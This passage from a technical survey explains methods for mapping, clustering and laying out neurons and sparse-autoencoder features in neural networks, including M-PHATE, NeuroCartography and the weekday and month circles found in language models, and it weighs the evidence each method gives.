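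The map also depends on the observations. Without D, neuron 1 has outputs 3, 2 and 1, and neuron 4 has outputs 1, 0 and 0. Their correlation rises from 0 to 0.87 and their distance falls from 1 to 0.13, although the network is the same. A neuron that gives the same output on every observation has no defined correlation, so the map has to omit it.

### Neurons that recognize the same digit

Rauber and colleagues drew the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of their MNIST convolutional network as points, and at first saw only ill-defined groups. They then coloured each neuron by how well it distinguishes 8s from the other digits. After training, the neurons that do this well were all close together, whereas in the same layer before training, the highest-scoring neurons were scattered across the plot. They found the same change for the other digits.

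The colours come from extremely randomized trees, a set of decision trees that divide the observations at partly random thresholds. A neuron scores highly if divisions based on its output separate the 8s well. This calculation uses the class labels, while the positions depend only on the correlations between neurons.

But the positions and colours both come from the same activations, so some agreement is inevitable. Suppose each observation is labelled 1 if it is an 8 and 0 otherwise. If two neurons each have a correlation of ρ with this label, their correlation with each other is at least 2ρ² − 1. For ρ = 0.9 this minimum is 0.62, so two very good detectors of 8s have to be fairly close in the plot. For ρ = 0.6 it is −0.28, so the two neurons may be uncorrelated. The best neurons of an untrained network are probably weak detectors, so they don't have to be close in the plot.

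The change during training is therefore good evidence that individual neurons become selective for a digit. Rauber and colleagues also say that these neurons work together. The correlation between the neurons doesn't show this, because neurons that merely duplicate each other would also be close together.

The researchers designed the discriminative neuron map to show all the classes at once. Each neuron gets a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The class with the highest score determines the hue of the neuron's point, and the score determines its saturation. A neuron that scores 0.9 for the digit 3 and 0.8 for the digit 5 thus gets a strong version of the colour for 3, and the map doesn't show its role in recognizing 5s. The scores are also relative to the other neurons, so a neuron can have a vivid colour for a class that no neuron in the layer detects well.

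On SVHN, almost all the neurons in the convolutional network's last hidden layer fall into compact groups of a single colour on the map. The researchers then selected neuron 460, which the map associates with the digit 3, and recoloured the activation projection by this neuron's output. The neuron was active on one of the two visual clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. It was also strongly active on an image in another cluster, a 5 that looks rather like a 3 and has a light background.

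The neuron map alone could not have shown that neuron 460 responds to only half of the 3s, because the trees distinguish inputs only by digit. If the layer has a matching neuron for 3s on dark backgrounds, the two neurons would have the same hue but hardly any correlation, and could be far apart on the map. It helps to use the neuron map to find a neuron and the activation projection to see which inputs activate it.

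### Following neurons through training

Rauber and colleagues suggested using neuron projections to study dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* using M-PHATE, which plots every neuron once per epoch to show how its role changes.

The program records each neuron's outputs on the same p images at every epoch. It standardizes each neuron's outputs, because a constant bias would otherwise account for most of the differences. For two neurons at the same epoch, the squared distance between the resulting lists z is

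‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² = 2p (1 − rᵢⱼ)

M-PHATE thus puts neurons with a correlation of −1 as far apart as possible, unlike the maps of Rauber and colleagues. Every list has one number per image, so neurons from layers of different sizes can appear in the same plot.

The next step is a graph with one node for each neuron at each epoch. It has only two kinds of links:

- Neurons at the same epoch have a link of strength exp(−(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ / σ)^α), where σ is the distance from neuron i to its k-th nearest neighbour at that epoch and α determines how fast the strength falls off.
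- The same neuron at two different epochs has a link of strength exp(−‖z − z′‖² / ε²), where ε is the same for all neurons.

The program treats the strengths as probabilities of moving from node to node in a random walk. It computes the probabilities that a walk of t steps from each node ends at each possible node, takes the logarithms of these probabilities, and uses MDS to place nodes with similar destinations close together.

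Gigante and colleagues applied this method to a perceptron with three layers of 64 neurons each, trained on MNIST for 300 epochs. The plot has 57,600 points, one for each neuron at each epoch. The neurons moved in large jumps at first and in smaller steps later, and those most active on the same digit gradually came together, often across layers. To check the plot, they counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were also among its ten nearest in the plot.

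| Method | Neighbours among other neurons at the same epoch | Neighbours among the same neuron's other epochs |
|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 26% | 95% |
| t-SNE on the M-PHATE graph | 13% | 91% |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 6% | 96% |
| Expected by chance | 5% | 3% |

M-PHATE is clearly the best of these methods at showing which neurons resemble each other, but it still misses about three out of four close neighbours. It shows a single neuron's path through training much more reliably than it shows which neurons are neighbours at a given epoch.

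To study how networks forget earlier tasks, the researchers also trained networks on five tasks in succession, each with two of the ten digits. In the networks that forgot most, the structure of the plot collapsed when the task changed. The researchers grouped the neurons before and after each change and measured how well the groupings agreed. Across nine combinations of task type and training method, agreement had a correlation of −0.94 with the final error. Most of this correlation comes from the three networks that had to choose among all ten digits. In the published averages for the other six, it is only about −0.1, so the plot can reveal a severe collapse but is little help in ranking networks that forget less.

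A second experiment compared eight networks, including one with dropout, one trained on random labels and one trained on random pixels. The last two can only memorize. The dropout network's neurons were the most spread out, with a total variance of 382, compared with 0.42 for random labels and 0.03 for random pixels. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between this variance and the gap between training and validation error was −0.98. It was −0.95 when the plots used only training images, so a plot might help predict how well a network generalizes before anyone tests it on new data. This use still needs testing on ordinary networks that differ less from one another. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks.

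### Maps of feature directions

The direction of a sparse feature is a vector, so UMAP can place all the features of a dictionary in the plane, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. Drawing this map requires no observations once the dictionary has been trained, but the map doesn't show when a feature is active.

Bricken and colleagues drew a joint map of three dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, for the same layer. The map shows tight clusters for particular contexts, such as Arabic script and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, the middle one has three and the largest has many more. The researchers call this pattern feature splitting.

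Of the three base64 features in the middle dictionary, one mostly responds to letters and another to digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits, probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The researchers did not understand the third feature until they decoded the strings that activate it and found ordinary text.

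To trace how features split, Bricken and colleagues compared features by their activations rather than their directions. They calculated the cosine similarity of two features' activations twice, first only on tokens where one feature is active and then only on tokens where the other is, and linked the features if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. Suppose a broad feature has the values 1, 1, 1, 1 on four tokens and a narrow one has 1, 0, 0, 0. The similarity is 0.5 where the broad feature is active and 1 where the narrow one is, so the features are linked. If the broad feature were active equally on a thousand tokens and the narrow one on only one of them, the larger value would still be 1, whereas the ordinary cosine similarity would fall to 0.03.

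Features can merge as well as split, so the resulting graph isn't a tree. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose has more specific related features in the largest dictionary. One predicts words such as "dataset" and "classifier", and another predicts words such as "quotient" and "subgroup".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made similar maps for a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The closest neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist regions in other countries are further still. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Around an immunology feature, vaccines and diseases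 form separate groups, and legal immunity is far from both. The area around "inner conflict" has themes but no clear clusters.

These examples suggest that direction reflects meaning, but they come from a few neighbourhoods that the researchers selected and interpreted themselves. A gap in a map is also poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

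Dead features can also create false structure, so it makes sense to remove them before drawing a map. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that features in language models are more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but that few have a nearly identical neighbour. In one dictionary where the researchers checked those few, the neighbour was always dead. In the image classifier InceptionV1, unlike in language models, a considerable share of features had a very similar neighbour.

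Bricken and colleagues' more ambitious explanation of feature splitting is that the model has a definite set of very specific features, arranged in groups, and that small dictionaries summarize each group. If so, increasingly large dictionaries should eventually stop finding new features. But continuous concepts such as temperature may have no final list of features, because a dictionary can always divide a range of temperatures into narrower ranges.

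### Newer uses and criticisms

Researchers still use UMAP to explore feature directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to models that detect suicidal thoughts in text and compares the maps of models trained on different datasets. The paper appropriately describes this as exploratory and qualitative, since two UMAP runs can differ even on identical vectors. Researchers would need to confirm a difference between two maps with the original directions before attributing it to the training data.

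Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, criticize such maps because the points for tens of thousands of features cover each other, and because reducing thousands of dimensions to two separates similar features and brings unrelated ones together. Their tool shows only features related to chosen concepts, such as foods and animals, and adds a graph called a ball mapper next to the UMAP plot.

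A ball mapper draws balls of a fixed radius around selected points until the balls cover all the points. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a point. With a radius of 3, two balls cover the observations A to D. The ball around A contains A and B, and the ball around C contains B, C and D. Both contain B, so the graph has two linked nodes.

Yan and colleagues applied the tool to dictionaries of about 65,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. One node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. Another contained three features about music albums, two of which were nearest neighbours in the original space, although UMAP distorted the distance between them. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the ball mapper showed several smaller ones. The graph depends on the radius. The researchers give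 examples of the graph's advantages but don't measure how often it is right. The tool selects features by automatically generated descriptions, so a feature with a bad description can be placed under the wrong concept or left out.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses groups of similar directions without drawing a map. In a dictionary for Mistral-7B, it links features with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and counts how many principal components account for 80% of the variance in each connected group. The median group has 1.67 times as many features as components. For GPT-2, grouped by a different method, the ratio is 2.18. The paper concludes that several features share each low-dimensional structure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even ten perpendicular directions would give a ratio of 1.25.

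### Pointing the same way and firing together

A map of feature directions shows which features point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. It does not show which features fire together, meaning that they are often active on the same observations. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, with one feature for each day. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. For days three apart, it is −0.90. All seven features belong to one structure, but some point in nearly opposite directions, and they may never fire together.

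Features can also fire together without pointing in the same direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports features in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the last digit of a year and others that respond to its decade. A year such as 1984 can activate both kinds.

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of five similarity measures best recovers known groups of features. They compared nine features with each other, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity of directions and correlation of activations both failed to separate the three groups. The probability that one feature is active given that another is active worked well, as did the Ising coupling, a measure from physics.

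The Ising model describes each feature as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and gives a combination of states the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The h values account for how often each feature is active by itself. The coupling J measures the direct relationship between two features, and is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. Bhalla and colleagues treat both positive and negative couplings as signs that features belong to the same group, much as Rauber and colleagues did by taking the absolute value of the correlation.

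Correlation can miss features that avoid each other when both are rare. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens. By chance, they would coincide on 1 token in 10,000, but they actually coincide on 1 in 100,000. Their correlation is only −0.009, which is practically indistinguishable from no relationship. For two features alone, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln(p₁₁ p₀₀ / (p₁₀ p₀₁))

where p₁₁ is the probability that both are on, p₀₀ that both are off, and the other two that only one is on. This gives −0.58, a clear sign that the features avoid each other. The disadvantage is that such rare coincidences take a lot of text to count.

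The method also recovered sets of features for temperature, colour and political bias without being given the groups, and found a new set for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison of the five measures covered only nine features, though, which the researchers had selected using known concepts. They describe grouping features afterwards as a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things. They also suggest that several dictionaries can divide the same curve in equally valid ways, which could help explain why Paulo and Belrose found so few features in common between training runs.

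On a larger scale, features' directions match their activity more closely. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups features by how often they occur together and checks where the groups are in the space of directions. All five of its co-occurrence measures revealed a region of features for code and mathematics. Features for the same broad subject may therefore be close together on a map of directions, even if small neighbourhoods on the map don't show which features fire together.

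Researchers can also place features by their activity. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) did this for a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity by applying UMAP to each feature's activations across trials. One group of 14 features responded only to striped patterns drifting in a particular direction. Activity also lets researchers compare features from different models, even though the features' directions belong to different spaces. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random seeds and matched each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other. The matched features' activations had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

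## Clustering neurons, features and activations

People looking at a map of neurons or features judge by eye where one group ends and the next begins. A clustering algorithm uses a fixed rule instead. The groups it returns, called computed clusters, can differ from visual clusters, which are groups that look separate in a plot, and from classes, which are labels that people gave the observations beforehand.

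The house-number images of SVHN have ten classes, but each digit formed two visual clusters, one dark and one light. An algorithm set to find ten clusters will return ten, but they may not match the ten digits. Suppose that, of the four observations A to D, A and B belong to one class and C and D to another. The four form a single arc in the PCA plot, so there are two classes but only one visual cluster. Some algorithms return the two classes, while others group B with C because they are the closest pair.

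### Clustering algorithms

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program starts with k centres, often randomly chosen observations. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. No step can increase the sum

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where μ(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains observation i. The result can depend on the start. With k = 2 and starting centres at A and D, the clusters are AB and CD, and the sum is 7. With starting centres at A and B, the program stops with A alone and the other three together, at a sum of 12.7, because B is slightly closer to the centre of its own cluster than to A. Researchers therefore usually run k-means from many starts and keep the result with the lowest sum.

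Mean shift requires the user to choose a radius, called the bandwidth, rather than the number of clusters. Starting from each observation, the algorithm averages all observations within that radius, moves to the average, and repeats until the position stops changing. The paths tend to end where observations are dense, and observations whose paths end at the same place form a cluster.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. The user chooses how to measure the distance between clusters (such as between their nearest members, or on average over all pairs) and where to cut the tree. The algorithm never undoes a merge, so if it is clustering four vectors A, B, C and D and merges B and C first, no cut can produce the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}.

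Graph-based methods work with links between items. The simplest one links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected part of the graph as a cluster. Two very different items can then share a cluster through a chain of intermediate ones. Spectral clustering also uses the strengths wᵢⱼ of the links. It gives each item coordinates f that keep

½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

small, so strongly linked items get similar coordinates. A constraint rules out the useless solution in which all items have the same coordinate. The program then runs k-means on these coordinates.

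| Method | What the user fixes | Clusters of the four observations |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Number of clusters, starting centres | AB and CD, or A and BCD, for k = 2 |
| Mean shift | Bandwidth | Four clusters at bandwidth 3, AB and CD at 4, one cluster at 5 |
| Hierarchical | Distance between clusters, where to cut | A, BC and D, for a cut at three clusters |
| Connected parts of a graph | Similarity measure, threshold | A, BC and D for links shorter than 2.5; one cluster for links shorter than 2.7 |
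| Spectral | Similarity measure, number of clusters | AB and CD, for two clusters and UMAP's link weights |

### Before or after projection

Researchers can cluster the original vectors and use a plot only to display the result, or they can cluster the positions of the points in the plot. Clustering the plotted points is faster, and the clusters look tidier because they match the groups people see, but it carries over the projection's errors. For example, when the four observations are plotted by neuron 4 alone, an algorithm that looks for two clusters will pair A with D, although they are the farthest apart in the full layer.

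Clustering a t-SNE or UMAP plot also picks up the distortions of the projection. When t-SNE breaks a group into fragments, a clustering algorithm applied to the plot returns the fragments as separate clusters. It would also find sharp clusters in the t-SNE plot of an impostor dataset. In UMAP, changing the minimum distance would change which clusters mean shift finds at a given bandwidth.

If clusters computed from the original vectors match the groups in a plot, the match is some evidence for both, because the two methods could have disagreed. The match is no evidence if the clusters were computed from the plot itself. Reducing the vectors to 50 or 100 principal components before clustering is less risky than reducing them to two, but it can still hide some clusters.

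### Direction or strength

The similarity measure can matter more than the clustering algorithm. Liu and colleagues' tool CNNVis describes each neuron by its average activation on each class.

| Neuron | Average activations | Cosine similarity to P | Euclidean distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Q | (4, 1, 0) | 0.999 | 1 |
| R | (0, 1, 6) | 0.03 | 7.81 |
| S | (0.5, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 4.59 |

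S has exactly the same profile as P at a tenth of the strength, so clustering by cosine similarity puts P, Q and S in one cluster and R in another. With Euclidean distance and k = 3, k-means separates S from P and Q only because S is weaker.

Cosine similarity is useful for comparing which classes neurons prefer, but it is sensitive to noise in weak neurons. If the measured average on the third class is 0.3 too high, the cosine similarity between S's measured and true profiles falls to 0.86, while the same error leaves P's at 0.998. It may be best to remove nearly silent neurons before clustering by cosine similarity. Class averages also hide differences within a class, such as the fact that neuron 460 in the SVHN network responds only to 3s on light backgrounds.

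### NeuroCartography

NeuroCartography, an interactive system from 2021, clusters the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 to find those that detect the same concept. In a convolutional layer, a neuron's output is an activation map, a grid with one value per position in the image. Comparing the maps of every pair of neurons on 1.2 million images would take too long, so the system works in two stages.

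For each neuron, the first stage lists the 200 images that produce the highest values in the neuron's activation map. The similarity of two neurons is the Jaccard similarity of their lists, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two neurons with 100 images in common have a similarity of 100/300, or about 0.33.

The system estimates these similarities with a technique called min-hashing. It numbers all the images in a random order and keeps only the lowest number on each neuron's list. The lowest number on the two lists combined is equally likely to belong to any of their images, and the two neurons' values match only if that image is on both lists. The probability of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity. The system repeats this with different random orders, arranges the values in b bands of r values each, and groups two neurons if they agree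 on every value in at least one band. For neurons with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 2,000 bands of 3 values, two neurons that share only 36 of their 200 images still have about an 86% probability of passing the first stage, so this stage removes only pairs with very little in common.

Detectors for cars and roads may well pass this stage, since cars and roads often appear in the same photographs. The second stage compares where in the image the neurons respond. It samples up to 100 images from a group's lists, marks every position where a neuron's activation is above zero, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the marked areas. The settings are much stricter, with 20 bands of 15 values. On one image, two neurons with an overlap of 0.9 have a 99% chance of a match, while two with an overlap of 0.5 have a 0.06% chance. But a match on a single image is enough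 to put two neurons in the same cluster. If the hashing is independent for each image, an overlap of 0.7 gives a 9% chance of a match on one image and a 61% chance of at least one match over ten.

The clusters can be quite specific. The developers found that detectors for curves at different angles passed the first stage together but not the second, because they respond at different positions.

To relate concepts that occur together, such as dog faces and dog tails, the system learns a vector Vᵢ for each neuron. For each image, it lists the neurons that have the image among their top 200, shuffles the list and takes each pair of neighbours. A list of 50 neurons gives 49 pairs instead of all 1,225. For each pair i and j, training then minimizes

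−log σ(Vᵢ · Vⱼ) − Σₘ [log(1 − σ(Vᵢ · Vₘ)) + log(1 − σ(Vⱼ · Vₘ))]

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and m runs over ten randomly chosen neurons. The first term pulls the pair together and the rest push the random neurons away. If a is paired with b and b with c, a and c also move closer, so the sampled pairs can convey relationships between neurons that never formed a pair. UMAP then places the vectors in the plane.

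In the resulting plot, a few neurons were far from all the others, and these detect watermarks. Watermarks can appear on a picture of anything, so these neurons often fire together but have no particular connection to other concepts. Four of the watermark neurons in one layer also share a computed cluster. This is better evidence because it does not depend on the plot, although it uses the same lists of images.

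Users can also activate a cluster without an input image, by setting its activation maps to 1 everywhere, and see which clusters in later layers respond. Activating a cluster for dog faces triggered later clusters for furry dog faces. This shows which concepts the network's connections can link, but no photograph produces such an activation, so the network may behave differently on real images.

To evaluate NeuroCartography's clusters, its developers recruited 244 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task showed image patches for six neurons. Either five of the neurons came from one cluster and the sixth did not, or all six were random. Participants selected the neurons that belonged together, if any, and described what they had in common. For comparison, some tasks used clusters that the researchers had picked by hand.

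| | NeuroCartography | Hand-picked | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people included a neuron that didn't belong | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% (random neurons) |
| Probability that a true member ranks above an intruder | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.5 (chance) |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 (descriptions of different clusters) |

Neurons in the second row are ranked by the share of participants who included them. The automatic clusters are clearly better than chance and not much worse than the hand-picked ones. The 30.6% for random neurons shows how readily people see a pattern where there is none.

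The study tested whether the clusters make sense to people, not whether the network uses them. Participants also saw only patches that strongly activate each neuron, so a neuron that responds more weakly to several other concepts could still look coherent. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that labels for crowd-sourced evaluations of this kind are expensive to collect and that people's ratings are noisy. NeuroCartography also can't divide a polysemantic neuron between clusters. It has to treat InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and car fronts as one unit, which is a reason to cluster sparse features instead.

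### Features active in the same texts

*The Geometry of Concepts* compared features' activity with their directions, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. Two features therefore count as occurring together if they are active in the same block, even if they are never active on the same token.

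The phi coefficient, the correlation between two on-off variables, worked best. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they coincide in about 10 blocks and phi is about 0. If they coincide in 55, phi is 0.5. The researchers also tried the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of blocks in which both features are on or both are off. It is about 0.82 for the unrelated features and 0.91 for the related ones. Because it counts all the blocks in which neither feature is active, it hardly distinguishes a strong relationship from none when features are rare.

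Spectral clustering with two clusters separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three clusters, the English features split into one cluster for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers. The researchers identified these subjects by running 10,000 documents through the model and checking which cluster had the highest share of active features in each type of document.

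They then tested in two ways whether the co-activation clusters matched the features' geometry. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured the agreement between the two sets of clusters. It was 954 standard deviations above the agreement for randomly permuted labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-activation cluster from its direction, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

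These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the match is. With thousands of features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The figures also don't show that two or three is the right number of clusters, since the researchers chose those numbers.

The same study shows how irrelevant variation can hide a cluster. If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the difference between the vectors for Austria and Vienna should resemble the difference between those for Switzerland and Bern. The researchers applied k-means to such differences and at first found mostly noise. In the model's earliest layer, the main direction of variation was word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Removing such directions with linear discriminant analysis made the clusters much tighter. This method keeps the directions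 in which known groups differ most relative to the variation within them. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the method uses the group labels.

### Circles for weekdays and months

A single sparse feature is a direction, so it can't represent a circle, but a group of features can. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in three steps:

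- Cluster the features by the cosine similarity of their directions, using either a graph with a similarity threshold or spectral clustering.
- For each cluster, reconstruct the activation vectors from that cluster's features alone, and leave out observations on which none of them is active.
- Apply PCA to the reconstructed vectors and look for a structure that needs more than one dimension.

A graph with a threshold suits this purpose because it can connect distant points through a chain of neighbours. For seven days evenly spaced around a circle, a threshold of 0.5 links each day to its neighbours and so connects all seven, whereas k-means with a larger k might split the circle.

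In GPT-2, the method found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the correct order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the cluster was active. A standard PCA plot of the first two components could have missed them.

Engels and colleagues first noticed the circles by eye, so they developed two scores to find them automatically. One is high if no rotation of the plane makes the two coordinates independent. The other is low if few points lie in a narrow band across the plane, and a low score helps rule out pairs of features that are never active together. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the combined score ranked days 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another way of combining the scores ranked months 105th. The researchers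 could not explain why they found so few other interpretable structures. Cosine similarity may be part of the reason, since it failed to separate colours, days and temperatures in the test by Bhalla and colleagues.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle does not show that a model uses it to calculate.

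For the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, with day α at an angle of 2πα/7. They then moved the activation at the day's token to a different day's position on the circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their averages. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

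The plane found by clustering also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's average score minus the new answer's was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the fitted circle, where more negative means a stronger effect. When the researchers used the same planes in layer 6, the difference was −2.32 with the plane from clustering and 0.03 with the fitted one. Clustering apparently found a more stable direction than fitting to the task did.

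Research from 2026 confirms that the circles exist but disputes two conclusions about them. The first is that models do arithmetic by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The month's token has a circular representation, but the model combines the two numbers at the last token in layer 18, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day the model took as its input.

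Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that help calculate the sum in all the tasks they tested. The neurons form separate clusters by period. A neuron with a period of 10, for instance, responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Each neuron's output also points in the direction that represents the same period. This match makes the clusters more convincing, because a neuron could have responded to one period and written to the direction for another.

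The second disputed conclusion is that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" shifted a day towards the previous one and "very late" towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B for 22 clock times. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but the shift was at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

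Gupta and colleagues also moved the layer 2 activation around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. The evidence now favours seven clusters arranged in a circle over a continuous curve, at least for weekdays. The smooth line in a plot of the weekday circle may only be a curve that researchers drew through seven averages.

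### Testing whether a cluster is real

Clustering algorithms can return clusters even when the data have none. For example, k-means with k = 2 cuts a line of many evenly spaced points in the middle. This reduces the sum of squared distances to the centres by 75% and gives an average silhouette score of 0.63, which is higher than the 0.43 for AB and CD. A score therefore needs a baseline. One can be made by shuffling each neuron's outputs across the observations separately, which keeps each neuron's range of values but destroys the relationships between neurons. Clustering the shuffled matrix in the same way shows what score to expect without any joint structure. The points on the line have only one coordinate, so shuffling just reorders them, and their score is no better than the baseline.

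What a permutation test can show depends on what it shuffles. *The Geometry of Concepts* permutes the cluster labels, which tests whether two sets of clusters agree but not whether either set has clear boundaries.

A stable cluster reappears when researchers change the starting positions, the sample of observations or the training seed. Researchers usually compare two results by counting the pairs of items that both group together or both keep apart. For example, the k-means results AB/CD and A/BCD agree on three of the six pairs, which is the number expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance agreement and gives 0. For sparse features, it also makes sense to train a second dictionary, since many features change with the random seed. A group can be stable even if its individual members are not, for example if two dictionaries divide the same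 circle at different points.

Testing on held-out data guards against clusters that fit only one sample. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 text excerpts ending in a weekday, used about a third to find the plane of the circle, and analysed the rest. *The Geometry of Concepts* tested its classifier on held-out features, but its co-activation clusters came from a single collection of documents. Counting co-activations again on new documents would test whether the clusters persist.

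Only an intervention can show that a cluster matters to the network. It should be compared with an equally large change elsewhere. In the experiment on predicted hours, for example, Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation the same distance in a random direction. A successful intervention shows that the group has an effect, but gives little evidence about whether each member belongs to it. For neurons, researchers could silence the members one at a time and then all together. If silencing any one neuron has no effect but silencing all of them does, the neurons probably duplicate each other. NeuroCartography suggests a similar test as future work, tracking accuracy while removing neurons.

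## Drawing a network as a layered directed graph

A cluster shows which neurons behave alike. Drawing the network as a directed acyclic graph adds where their input comes from and what they influence. The main difficulty is size. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million connections between them. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, neighbouring neurons would be less than three pixels apart, and the lines between the layers would merge into a solid block.

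A good layout can make a sparse graph readable, but a dense graph also requires choosing which neurons to merge and which connections to leave out.

### Layered layout

The usual way to draw a directed acyclic graph is a layered layout, which puts the nodes in rows so that all arrows run the same way. *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the most common method, the Sugiyama algorithm. The algorithm assigns the nodes to rows, reorders each row to reduce crossings, and then sets the coordinates.

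A simple rule for assigning rows is to put nodes without incoming arrows at the top and every other node one row below its lowest predecessor. Some arrows, such as those for connections that skip a layer, then span several rows. The program splits each of these into a chain of short arrows by inserting a dummy node in every row it passes through. The dummy nodes are hidden in the final drawing.

Finding the order with the fewest crossings can take too long for large graphs, so programs use approximate rules. The barycentre rule sorts the nodes of a row by the average position of their neighbours in the row above. Suppose the upper row has nodes a, b and c at positions 1, 2 and 3, the lower row has p, q and r, and the edges are a–r, a–p, b–p and c–q. The order p, q, r gives two crossings, because a–r crosses both b–p and c–q.

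| Lower node | Neighbours above | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| p | a, b | 1.5 |
| q | c | 3 |
| r | a | 1 |

Sorting by average position gives the order r, p, q, which has no crossings. In a graph with many rows, the program sweeps down and up several times, reordering one row at a time. The rule doesn't always give the best order, but if the upper row is fixed and some order of the lower row has no crossings, the rule gives such an order.

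Setting the coordinates means spacing out the nodes without changing their order. If nodes must be at least 1 apart, r and p can't both be at their average positions. A reasonable compromise puts r at 0.75, p at 1.75 and q at 3, directly below c.

Reordering the neurons within each layer cannot reduce the number of edge crossings between two fully connected layers. Every lower neuron has the same neighbours, so sorting the lower neurons by the average position of their neighbours leaves them all tied. Any two upper neurons and any two lower neurons are joined by four edges, exactly two of which cross each other. Two layers of 1,000 neurons therefore always have about 250 billion crossings. Reducing that number requires removing edges, merging nodes or using another kind of drawing.

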